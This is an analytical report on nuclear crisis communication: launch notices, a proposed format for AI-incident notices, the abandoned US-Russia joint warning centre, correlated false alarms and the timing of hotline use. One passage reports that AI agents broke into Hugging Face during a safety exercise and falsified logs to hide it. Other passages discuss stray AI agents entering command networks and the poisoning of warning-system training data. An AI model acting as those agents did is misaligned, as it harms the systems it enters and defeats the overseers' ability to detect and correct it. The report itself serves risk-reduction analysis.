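On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India could have warned Pakistan by hotline. The officers in charge of military operations on each side have had one since about 1971, and in 2005 the two governments agreed on another between their foreign ministries to reduce nuclear risks. According to Alberque and colleagues, India used none of its hotlines and acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe it was a deliberate provocation or a test.

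Pakistan's air defence officers could have learned from a call within minutes that a single missile had been fired by accident and that no more were coming. The explanation came two days later, when it could only account for the wreckage.

Neither agreement clearly required India to call Pakistan. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, and India treats the BrahMos as a conventional one. An Indian officer who read both could have concluded in good faith that he had no duty to notify Pakistan. But Pakistani officers could not tell from the radar track which category the missile belonged to. A duty to report should therefore depend on what the neighbour might see and fear, not on how the sender classifies its own equipment.

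### China's notices of 2024 and 2026

China fired a land-based intercontinental missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024 and a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026. *From declaration to feasibility*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations, incorrectly describes the 2024 missile as submarine-launched too. China's Rocket Force announced the launch of an intercontinental missile that day.

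The missile China tested in 2024 flew more than 11,000 km, in the country's first such test over the Pacific since 1980. Beijing said it had notified "relevant countries", reportedly Australia, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that China had given "some advance notice" and approved of its doing so, according to Mothership's *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire* (2024).

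The 2026 missile was a JL-2 or JL-3, according to *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It flew about 7,300 km from the South China Sea, probably over parts of the Philippines. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2026) that Beijing had given the United States a few hours' notice and no details. New Zealand's foreign minister also complained that notice came only "hours" before the launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. The Korea Times' *Korea, US, 39 other countries call for advance notice of ICBM, SLBM* (2026) overstates slightly in calling it a surprise launch, because China did give notice, though late and with little information.

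China also issues warnings to ships and aircraft before many of its launches. These give a danger zone and a time but don't identify what will fall there. CSIS infers from the warnings for 6 July that China may have considered a second test that day, fired from the Bohai Sea over Japan. Careful analysts can learn a good deal from these warnings, but they don't reassure radar crews.

On 11 August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches, stating the class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the direction. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that others should not exploit Beijing's "goodwill" in providing notice (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). His reply treated notice as a favour that a government can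 withhold.

Yet China has had to give Russia 24 hours' notice of many launches for over fifteen years, so the deadline can't be impractical for its forces. Alberque and colleagues suggest that Beijing may fear alerting American intelligence to its launches, and that it worries risk reduction would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. The first fear has some basis, since a day's notice gives American ships and aircraft more time than a few hours' notice to get into position to record a test. A confidential two-way agreement like the one with Russia would probably suit Beijing better than the Hague Code, whose members share their notices with one another.

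### Designing an AI notice

No government has published a format for reporting an AI incident in nuclear forces, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no public format either. The nearest precedent is for cyber incidents, which the United States and Russia began reporting to each other in 2013. European states and the United States have a parallel arrangement, which they first used for the SolarWinds cyberattack.

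According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American centre handled only 26 cyber notices under both arrangements from 2017 to 2022, but exchanged more than 2,000 messages under New START in 2022 alone. A shortage of cyber incidents is unlikely to explain the difference. Governments report planned and routine events but mostly keep quiet about embarrassing ones.

That is a reason to keep the notice short and its triggers few. Alberque and colleagues likewise conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states have lasted, while broader and more intrusive ones have tended to fail. The following design is only a suggestion.

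| Trigger | Who reports, and when | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|
| A false alert leaves the warning centre, by summoning leaders or changing the readiness of forces | The state that had the alert, within an hour of cancelling it, and again within 30 days | Times, what the other side may have seen, whether software was the cause, and whether that software is still in use |
| An AI agent enters another state's nuclear command or warning network without its operators' approval | The state that finds its own agent there, or one run by a company under its jurisdiction, within an hour of finding it | When it entered, what its operators meant it to do, whether it has stopped, and how to recognise it |
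| A major nuclear exercise uses automated systems | The organiser, at least 14 days ahead | Dates, region, types of forces, and whether any automated system has a connection to live weapons |

The false-alert notice needs two messages because engineers may take weeks to find the cause, and a rival that has seen bombers move can't wait that long. The first goes out for any false alert that passes the threshold, whatever the suspected cause. The second reports whether investigators traced the alert to software. Both cover all software, so nobody has to decide whether a program counts as AI.

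The threshold keeps the number of notices low. If two warning centres each produce nine false reports a year, as in the earlier review example, reporting all 18 would give the rival a running record of the system's reliability. If one in 20 reaches the leadership and the state reports only those, it sends about one notice a year.

A first message from state B to state A might contain the following:

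- Event: false missile alert, now over.
- Time: 3 March, 02:10 to 02:24 GMT.
- What you may have seen: two bomber bases recalled their crews. Both had stood down by 03:00.
- What did not happen: no missile unit changed its readiness, and nobody gave a launch order.
- Cause: under investigation, software suspected.
- Next message: by 2 April.
- Reply: please have your warning centre repeat the times above.

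The notice should go to the duty officer in A's warning centre, through whatever permanent message centre the two states share, with a copy to the foreign ministry. The 1995 rocket launch is the reason for that order and for the last line. Washington and Moscow already have such a route. Gottemoeller and Zhukov could not establish whether China has a comparable office, so Beijing would first have to name one.

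The 14-day figure for the exercise notice comes from the 1989 agreement. Alberque and colleagues report that the two sides have used that agreement regularly. The two sides could add a line about automation to the notices they already exchange. The line matters because an exercise can involve real aircraft and message traffic, and a rival might wonder whether a program can turn a simulated order into a live one.

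### What a state would refuse to report

B would not tell A which sensor failed, who supplied the software or what input fooled it, because A could try to reproduce the fault, so the design leaves these details out. B might also refuse to admit a false alert during a crisis, because that would show that its crews were nervous and its software unreliable. Sending the first message would still be in B's interest, since B doesn't want A to respond to the movement of its bombers.

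Intrusions are much harder to cover with notifications. Governments break into one another's networks on purpose and would never report it, so the trigger for a notice only covers programs that went further than their operators intended. If state A catches one of state B's AI agents in its command network, B could also use a notice as an alibi, calling the intrusion an accident whether or not it was one. A should give much more weight to a notice that arrives before it has found the intruder, because a spy agency has little reason to expose an operation that is still secret.

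Launches are easier to report than false alarms or AI incidents. A state chooses the date of a test, but it usually discovers a software fault only after it has occurred. Everyone can also agree on what counts as a launch, while investigators may argue for months about whether software, a sensor or a tired officer caused a false alert. Reporting a fault also reveals a weakness, whereas announcing a launch draws attention to a missile that probably works.

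Launch notices differ from notices of false alarms and AI incidents mainly because rivals can see launches. American satellites would detect a large Russian missile whether or not Moscow announced it, so the notice reveals little and silence looks suspicious. If a warning program fails and no forces move, nobody outside will know, and the state loses nothing by keeping quiet. Even after a visible accident in 2022, when India mistakenly fired a missile into Pakistan, India took two days to explain what had happened.

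Perry World House thinks cooperation may be easier on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. If so, it would be practical to start with notifications of exercises, which states plan in advance and rivals can partly observe. Notifications of false alerts that cause visible force movements could follow. Notifications about stray AI agents would come last, since a government would have to admit that it can lose control of one.

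## Sharing early-warning data: the Joint Data Exchange Center

A warning crew can learn from a launch notice what a rival plans to fire. With shared early-warning data, the crew could also see what the rival's satellites and radars are detecting and check an alarm against a second set of sensors. The United States and Russia agreed on the idea in September 1998. In June 2000 they signed a plan for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work the same shifts, but the center never opened.

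The United States feared that Russia would mistakenly detect a missile attack. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains that the United States could check for a large attack with both satellites and radars. Russia could not watch every approach continuously with even one kind of sensor, so it was more likely to have a false alarm.

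Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, agrees that the system was in decline but thinks the danger was easy to overstate. The Soviet Union had never covered every launch area. It wanted to detect a massive attack, not single missiles, and gave early warning a limited role in its nuclear operations. If he is right, the centre would have addressed a smaller risk than Washington believed, though still one that justified the cost of a modest building.

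### The temporary centre in Colorado

Russia broke off the talks in spring 1999 to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but returned because of the year-2000 computer bug. American officials thought a date error might shut down Russian warning satellites or make them send false data, though they did not expect missiles to launch themselves.

Joint shifts began at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado on 30 December 1999 and ran until mid-January. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). For any launch, their screens would show the time and place of lift-off, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. If something looked wrong, the officers would discuss it and the Russians would call Moscow on a secure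 phone line.

The United States supplied all the electronic data and processed it first. The Americans had wanted both countries to contribute, but Russian officials did not want to expose the strengths and weaknesses of their system, an American defence official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. Russia had also backed away from a proposal to place American officers there at the same time, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*.

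The crews saw Russia fire three Scud missiles at Chechnya, but the missiles' range was below the centre's 500 km reporting limit. They saw nothing else of note. The officers got on well and tested the procedures, but because there was no false alarm, nobody learned whether a commander in Moscow would have believed what he was told by telephone.

### What the Moscow centre would have shown

Clinton and Putin signed the plan on 4 June 2000, and *The President's Trip to Europe* (White House, 2000) contains its full text. Each side would report launches that its own system detected, in "near real time, if possible". The reports would contain conclusions drawn from the sensor readings, but not the readings themselves.

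| Item in a report | Precision | What the other side would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | One minute | Little |
| Launch place | One minute of latitude and longitude, or about 2 km | Little |
| Missile type | General class, such as intercontinental | The model and what it carries |
| Direction | One degree | The target: at a range of 8,000 km, one degree covers about 105 km |
| Impact area | To be agreed later | Possibly a great deal |
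| Impact time | One minute, if known | Little |
| Number | "Single" or "multiple" | Whether there are two missiles or two hundred |

Steinbruner adds that the reports would have given no measure of statistical uncertainty, so a Russian officer could not have judged whether a small difference from Russia's own data mattered.

The two sides planned to widen the exchange in phases, starting with their own long-range missiles and space rockets, then adding their shorter-range missiles above certain limits, and finally including other countries' launches that might threaten or confuse one of them. A related December 2000 agreement was to supply the centre with advance notice of launches, according to the Arms Control Association.

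Two Americans and two Russians would have been on duty at any time. Their tasks included resolving "ambiguous situations", but the plan left the procedure to a joint commission that would normally meet twice a year. If Russian radars had shown a missile and the American report had shown nothing, the four officers could presumably have asked their national warning centres to check again. But under the plan, neither side would identify the source of its data. The Russians might never have learned whether the Americans had checked a satellite, a radar or both, which is the first thing a crew needs to know when two reports disagree.

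### Why it never opened

Officials blamed the delay on disputes over taxes and liability. Russia insisted that the American contractors renovating the building pay import duties and taxes, and refused to exempt them from liability, according to Bleek's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System*. In 2001 a Pentagon official told a seminar that the delay "essentially boils down to diplomatic issues", Fox News reported. American officials also feared that conceding would set a precedent for their dealings elsewhere. Admiral James Ellis later cited cost-sharing as well, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*.

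These disputes could stop the project because the two governments' plan postponed the question of taxes and prohibited construction until they had agreed on liability. The Colorado centre had avoided both problems because the Americans set it up on their own base.

Steinbruner's account suggests that politics mattered more. In July 1999 Clinton signed a law committing the United States to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. This required changes to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that Russia would not accept. Clinton and Putin apparently signed the plan for the centre in June 2000 partly to get around this deadlock. The Bush administration, which took office the following January, was keener on missile defence and suspicious of Clinton's projects, so it put the plan under review. There is no sign that Bush and Putin tried to settle the tax dispute when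 they first met in June 2001. By then the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot.

The timing supports Steinbruner. Work on shared warning stopped over Yugoslavia, resumed when both sides feared the Y2K computer bug, and stalled again when Washington lost interest. The legal dispute over taxes was real, but it lasted because neither government cared enough to end it. The two presidents could probably have settled it if they had badly wanted the centre.

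Secrecy probably contributed too. Steinbruner thought Russia would worry less than the United States about exposing its system, because everyone knew its limitations. Russia's refusal to share data in Colorado suggests the opposite, since a state with a weak warning system has reason to hide exactly where the gaps are.

The delay could have had serious consequences. On 10 May 2001, a few weeks before the exchange centre was due to open, a fire gutted a satellite control centre near Serpukhov and cut Russia's contact with four satellites that watched American missile fields. Bleek found reports that the interruption lasted anywhere from under a day to four days. An American data feed in Moscow would have covered the same fields.

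In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced that their experts were "intensifying dialogue" on the centre. The presidents now wanted it to be the basis for a launch-notification system open to other countries. The official text is on govinfo, the US government's document service. A year later the centre was still unbuilt, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010). The 2000 plan had a ten-year term, so it expired in June 2010 unless the two governments extended it.

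The weakness in Russia's early-warning system that prompted the plan has since returned. In December 2025 Podvig concluded from orbital data that only one of Russia's six newer warning satellites was still working, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). The system needs at least four. A few days later he published a post in *Russian Nuclear Forces* titled "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet", so the number is uncertain. In February 2026 Washington and Moscow agreed to resume high-level military contacts, and the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for nuclear talks, according to AFP's *Russia, US agreed that renewing nuclear talks necessary* (2026). The AFP article mentions no plan to share warning data.

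### Whether anyone would have believed it

Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not rely on American information when relations were tense. He wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own warning system instead. Steinbruner expected the centre to be modestly useful in normal times, but thought it might fail in a confrontation, when Russia would most fear a surprise attack and be most inclined to retaliate quickly.

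An American report of "no launch" would provide no evidence either way, because Washington would send it whether or not it was attacking. In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, the report would leave the odds of a real attack at roughly 10 to 1.

Live sensor readings would be better evidence because an attacker would have to fake a convincing empty sky and keep it consistent with whatever Russia's own sensors detected. Suppose an attacker could do this only one time in twenty, while an honest government's readings would always show an empty sky. Readings of an empty sky would then cut the chance of an attack to about 33%. That is still alarming, but it might persuade a leader to wait for radar data.

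Raw readings also reveal mistakes by the computers that process them. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2000) reports that when a training tape set off the false alarm of 1979, the Americans discovered the error by checking the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. Officers at the Moscow centre could not have made that check on American data.

Two other kinds of report would be easier to believe than a denial. The first is a report of a third country's launch, since the United States has little reason to lie to Russia about an Iranian missile. Steinbruner writes that the Russians wanted to begin with fuller data on a third country such as Iran, mainly because they thought they were more likely to get it. It is also the data they could trust most. The second is a report by one side that it has detected a launch by the other. If American computers falsely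 showed a Russian missile and the United States shared the warning, officers in Moscow would know at once that it was mistaken. Russia's denial might not convince Washington, but Russia could keep its forces still while the Americans checked again.

Shared data can also mislead when it stops arriving. In October 2026 Ukraine, which depends on American warnings of Russian ballistic missiles, received none for three days of attacks. Five missiles hit Kyiv on 12 October, and the sirens sounded only afterwards. A Ukrainian official said the Americans denied cutting off the warnings and claimed they hadn't seen the launch, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes intel sharing on Russian missile launches with Ukraine, Zelensky says*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio attributed the gap to a software error, according to Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống*.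 He may well have been right, but the Ukrainians could not tell whether the warnings had failed or been withheld. Russian officers would have even more reason to suspect that data was being withheld.

### Two systems that fail together

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) suggests that automated processing could help crews recognise false signals. Whether it would also make a second country's warning more useful depends on how often the two countries' systems make the same mistake.

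In the earlier review example, one faulty component misled two warning centres in the same country. A shared cause can also mislead the systems of two countries. Suppose the American and Russian systems each give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on about 1 day in 1,000,000. If 1 alarm in 10 has a cause that affects both systems, that rises to about 1 day in 10,000.

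| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Both systems give a false alarm | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day in 1,000,000 | About 2,700 years |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 day in 91,000 | About 250 years |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 day in 10,000 | About 27 years |
| 1 in 2 | About 1 day in 2,000 | About 5.5 years |

Better software does not necessarily make simultaneous false alarms less likely. If AI halved each country's false alarm rate from 1 day in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but caused one in ten of the remaining false alarms to occur in both systems, both would give a false alarm on about 1 day in 20,000. That is fifty times as often as two unrelated systems did before.

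The shared cause also makes a double alarm weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and both systems always detect a real one. If their errors are independent, a double alarm means about a 50% chance of attack. If a tenth of their errors are shared, the chance is about 1%. A crew that wrongly believed the systems were independent would overestimate the chance of attack about fiftyfold.

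Rivals' warning systems could easily make the same errors even if the countries never exchanged software. Real attack data is scarce, a problem *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also raises, so developers in both countries would have to rely on simulations and on recordings of test flights and space launches. Both countries' data might leave out the same unusual sunlight or the same kind of rocket. The developers might also start from the same openly available model.

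### Sharing the readings but keeping the software apart

Steinbruner's ideal was for both countries to receive all the sensor data as it was generated and apply the same algorithms to it, so that neither could hide anything in how it interpreted the data. This is a reasonable goal for software with written rules, which engineers from both sides could check. It would be dangerous with learned models, because any hidden error would appear on both countries' screens.

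It would be safer for the two sides to exchange sensor readings and each analyse them with software it had developed separately. They could also run one simple, rule-based program that both had inspected, and show its result beside the others. Steinbruner thought states could share their sensor output without describing how the sensors work. The output would still show how sensitive the sensors are, and the United States would give up some of its ability to launch a surprise missile attack. He thought this trade was worthwhile for the United States, but the Pentagon might disagree.

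Training models on foreign data also exposes them to data poisoning. If Russia trained its models on an American feed, the United States could in principle manipulate the data so that they missed a certain kind of launch. Russian engineers should therefore keep the feed out of their training data and display it separately from data from Russia's own sensors. The national system would then also keep working if the feed were suddenly lost.

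The 2000 report format would also need to change. "Launch detected" could mean that a model was 55% sure or 99% sure, so a report would have to include the model's confidence and how often similar reports had been wrong. It should also include the type of sensor and whether an officer had looked at the readings. Without the sensor type, the other side cannot tell whether two warnings are independent, and sharing it reveals much less than identifying the satellite.

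Shared data is more useful for doubting an alarm than for confirming one. If one system raises an alarm and the other, which would miss only 1 real attack in 100, stays silent, the silence cuts the odds of an attack to about a hundredth of what they were. This holds whether or not a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause. A second alarm raises the odds a thousandfold if the systems are independent, but only about tenfold if a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause. A sensible rule would let a conflicting reading from the other side delay a decision, but never let a matching one speed it up. A rival could exploit this rule by sending false reassurance, so the delay should last only until the state's own radars could detect the missiles.

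## Using hotlines when minutes count

A hotline is a protected link that two governments keep open so they can reach each other immediately in a crisis. Officers who share warning data can see what a rival's sensors have detected, but they have to ask the rival whether it meant to launch anything. A government whose missile has gone off course or whose software has malfunctioned also needs a way to explain what happened before the other side reacts.

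### From the 1963 teletype to the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, decode and translate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link the following June. It used teletype machines, not the red telephone of popular legend, and each side wrote in its own language. Leaders could reread a message before answering, and interpreters did not have to translate live. The two governments later moved the link to satellites and added fax machines, and they now reportedly exchange written messages over a secure computer network.

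Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which officials use every day for launch notices and treaty reports. The hotline, by contrast, is for the leaders and is mostly idle. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe how the American staff work round the clock, translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the agencies concerned. The staff also test the line every two hours with a person at the other end. Most messages follow formats that negotiators agreed on in advance, so a duty officer doesn't need a superior to approve the wording.

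In 1983 Senator Sam Nunn, who later campaigned for fail-safe reviews, and Senator John Warner proposed centres that would watch for any event that might lead to a nuclear incident, stay in contact during acts of nuclear terrorism and discuss doctrine. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role, which may be one reason the centres have lasted. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the American centre handled about as many New START messages as in earlier years, and the test messages continued even after Russia suspended the treaty.

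### What governments have used the lines for

American leaders used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from miscalculating, according to War on the Rocks. On 8 June 1967, for example, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and a US carrier sent aircraft towards the fighting. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate, which Soviet ships could not have learned by tracking them.

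Late in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. It wanted to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt, and a reassuring message would have defeated that purpose.

The United States went to DEFCON 3 again on 11 September 2001, but this time it wanted to reassure Russia. The Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a two-sentence message through the risk reduction centre, saying that the alert was due to the emergency and "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov count this as a success and note that Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush and offer help. It was an easy case, because Putin could see the reason for the alert on television. But Armitage could act quickly only because a working link, staffed at both ends, already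 existed.

On 31 October 2016, President Obama warned Putin about Russian cyber interference in the American election, which was eight days away. War on the Rocks writes that he used the hotline, but press reports from the time said he used the cyber channel that the risk reduction centres had opened in 2013. People often use "hotline" for both. Obama was making a demand rather than clearing up a misunderstanding, so the case shows little about how well such a link prevents accidents.

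None of these messages had to outrun a missile.

### Calls that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but the defence ministries did not get one until 2008.

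The defence hotline between the United States and China has been unreliable in crises. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and an American fighter shot it down, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore the hotline, but they have used it little since.

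Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, blames the Chinese hierarchy. She writes that no one in it wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A junior officer who picks up the phone might say something that the leaders later contradict, so not answering is the safest choice for him, even if it endangers his country.

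Leaders can also choose not to talk. China's defence ministry explained in 2023 that American conduct had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Suspending a line that the other side values is an easy way to punish that side. Beijing's worry that reducing risks emboldens American forces near China applies to hotlines too. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote a Chinese paper of August 2023 that puts preventing crises ahead of controlling them and accuses other states of creating crises while calling for risk reduction. That position is coherent if a crisis comes from a patrol that somebody ordered, but much weaker if it comes from a software fault, which neither side chose.

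### Two proposed lines for AI incidents

The September 2026 summit produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and an agreement on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which describe the channel in the same words except for their names for the technology.

There is no sign yet that the U.S.-China alert channel is working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. His remarks included no start date or details of how they would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'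 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next talks, which remain unconfirmed.

UDN also reports that officials were preparing the talks through the two countries' trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. If the channel stays there, an alert about a missile-warning network would go first to trade officials.

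Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

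Jiang, the Fudan University academic, has also proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to tell its rival that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to The Straits Times. Neither government has endorsed the idea.

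The closest official project is a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries agreed in September to sign "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Beijing seems keener on the memorandum, which is perhaps surprising given the unanswered calls. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, attributes the slow progress to disagreement among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department about how much the memorandum should cover. It adds that existing military arrangements suit collisions at sea or in the air, not nuclear crises. No one announced a signing at the Shenzhen summit.

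Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Past unanswered calls support their argument, since a new hotline doesn't change who is allowed to answer it.

### A message against a missile's flight

Suppose state A's sensors show a single missile coming from state B, and A uses a hotline to ask whether B launched it. The table compares the time A has with the time an exchange of messages would take.

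| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Detection and assessment | 10 | 5 |
| Left after assessment | 20 | 7 |

The 30-minute figure is the top of Hays's range for warning of an intercontinental attack. Hays allows only minutes for missiles launched from submarines, and estimates of around 12 minutes are common for one fired from a few thousand kilometres away. The seven minutes left are close to the six that Reagan complained about. The assessment time is an assumption. So are all the times in the next table, because governments don't publish how long they take to write to each other in an emergency.

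| Minutes | Improvised answer | Prepared answer |
|---|---|---|
| A's question reaches B | 2 | 2 |
| B checks its own forces | 5 | 5 |
| B drafts and approves an answer | 10 | 1 |
| Translation | 3 | 0 |
| The answer reaches A's leader | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 10 |

An improvised answer would come too late for either missile. A prepared answer would arrive ten minutes before the land-based missile landed, but three minutes after the submarine-launched one did.

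A could gain time by asking as soon as its satellites detect a launch, without waiting for the radars. If they detect it one minute into the flight, A has 29 minutes before the land-based missile hits and 11 before the submarine's does, so a prepared answer would arrive before impact in both cases. But if A wants to launch before impact, it also needs time to transmit the order. If that takes five minutes, the answer is again too late in the submarine case.

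Asking early would also mean asking more often, mostly about false alarms. The American military makes a similar trade-off in its warning system. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a study of a 2011 document that may since have changed, explains that commanders abroad accept more false reports of short-range missiles in return for speed. The standard is much stricter for an attack on North America, where a mistake could start a nuclear war. When staff at a theatre warning unit send a false report, they must cancel it immediately by data message and by conference call. An early question to a rival would need a similar cancellation, so that B isn't left wondering why A was worried.

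Even a prompt answer may be of little use, because B would deny launching whether or not it had, as in the example of the Moscow data centre. An admission is more useful because A can check it against its radars. If B reports that one missile has launched without an order and A's radars detect one, the radar data support the report. If they detect forty, A has reason to doubt it.

Establishing the facts can take far longer when software is involved. In July 2026 almost 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a government needed a week to recognise its own agent, five minutes of checking would not be enough,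 but it could still reply within minutes that it didn't know yet.

### Which incidents a hotline can help with

| Incident | What a hotline can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One missile launched by accident | Tell the target that no more are coming | Very short flights, and whether anyone uses the line |
| A false alarm on A's screens | Let A ask and B deny | B doesn't know about the alarm until A asks, and a denial proves little |
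| Bombers moving after a false alert | Explain the movement before A responds to it | B may prefer to look threatening |
| A stray AI agent in a rival's command network | Tell the victim that nobody ordered it, and how to stop it | The owner may not know that the agent is its own |
| Two automated cyber defences attacking each other | Keep people from adding a second round | The first exchange may be over in seconds |
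| A deliberate attack | Help to end the fighting later | The attacker can use the line to lie |

Hotlines work best when the sender knows what happened and the receiver has time to listen. Both conditions held when an Indian missile went astray in 2022, but the incident also showed that having a suitable hotline doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

Jiang's example is one of the worst cases for a hotline. If automated exchanges are too fast for people to intervene, they are also too fast for people with a hotline. His proposal would make more sense with a rule that defensive software may block an intrusion but must wait for a person's approval before striking back at its source. The wait would give officers time to use the hotline.

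### What makes a channel usable

- Staff test it every day. A test every two hours comes to 4,380 a year. If one in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason, such as a broken cable, that is about four silences a year, and one of them could fall in a crisis. The staff therefore need a second route for asking what went wrong. Hayes describes a useful rule from the American theatre warning system, whose units must immediately report any fault likely to last more than two minutes.
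- The people on duty may answer. Armitage could write his own message in 2001, but a duty officer cannot. Leaders could instead approve a short list of messages in advance and let the officer send any of them without asking again. That might suit Beijing, because the leadership would still control every word. It would also be a big change for a government that, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov put it, is "not at all accustomed" to routine communications without constant supervision from above.
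- Both sides have agreed on the messages and translated them. Three would cover much of the need:
  1. One of our missiles has launched without an order, and we have launched no others.
  2. Software of ours is acting without an order, and we are trying to stop it.
  3. We are checking, and will write again in ten minutes.
- Authentication doesn't depend on recognising anyone. A cloned voice or a faked video could imitate a president on an ordinary call. A written message on a dedicated link, with codes that both sides change regularly, is much harder to fake. The receiver can also confirm it through a second link in case an intruder has taken over the first. Codes prove where a message came from, but not that it is true.
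- A backup exists. Washington needed one in 2001, when the Pentagon's link failed. The Institute for Security and Technology has a project called Catalink to build a communications system that would keep working in a conflict.

The third message is the most useful because an honest government can send it almost at once. The first is the most dangerous to believe because an attacker could send it to delay a response. The receiver should give it weight only until its own radars can count the missiles. A fuller notice on the cause of an AI incident can follow once investigators know more.

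Even trained crews don't always answer a call. Hayes notes that when American warning staff call a conference about a missile launch, they are instructed to expect no reply from some participants, particularly in a real event. The caller records "Nothing Heard", goes on to the next participant and normally tries the missing one on another line. Rivals could agree to do the same, trying another line before treating an unanswered call as a sign of attack.

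Washington and Beijing also need to decide which line to use. A fault in AI software inside a nuclear warning system could fall to the AI channel, the defence hotline or the presidents' line, and staff on each line might assume that another team was handling it. The simplest rule would be to send anything involving nuclear command to the defence line first, with copies to the other two.

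## Bringing in states with smaller arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union developed hotlines, launch notices and risk reduction centres for two very large arsenals. The other seven nuclear-armed states have far fewer weapons. China, which has the most of the seven, has about 600 warheads, compared with about 5,000 for the United States. Some of these states hold back from sharing information because, if both sides disclose the same facts, the side with fewer weapons gives away more.

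### Why the same disclosure costs a small state more

According to Wu Riqiang's chapter on transparency in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, Chinese scholars often tell Americans that Washington could publish its exact number of warheads without weakening its deterrent, because the American arsenal is so large. If China published how many warheads it has and where they are, they argue, an attacker would have a better chance of destroying them all.

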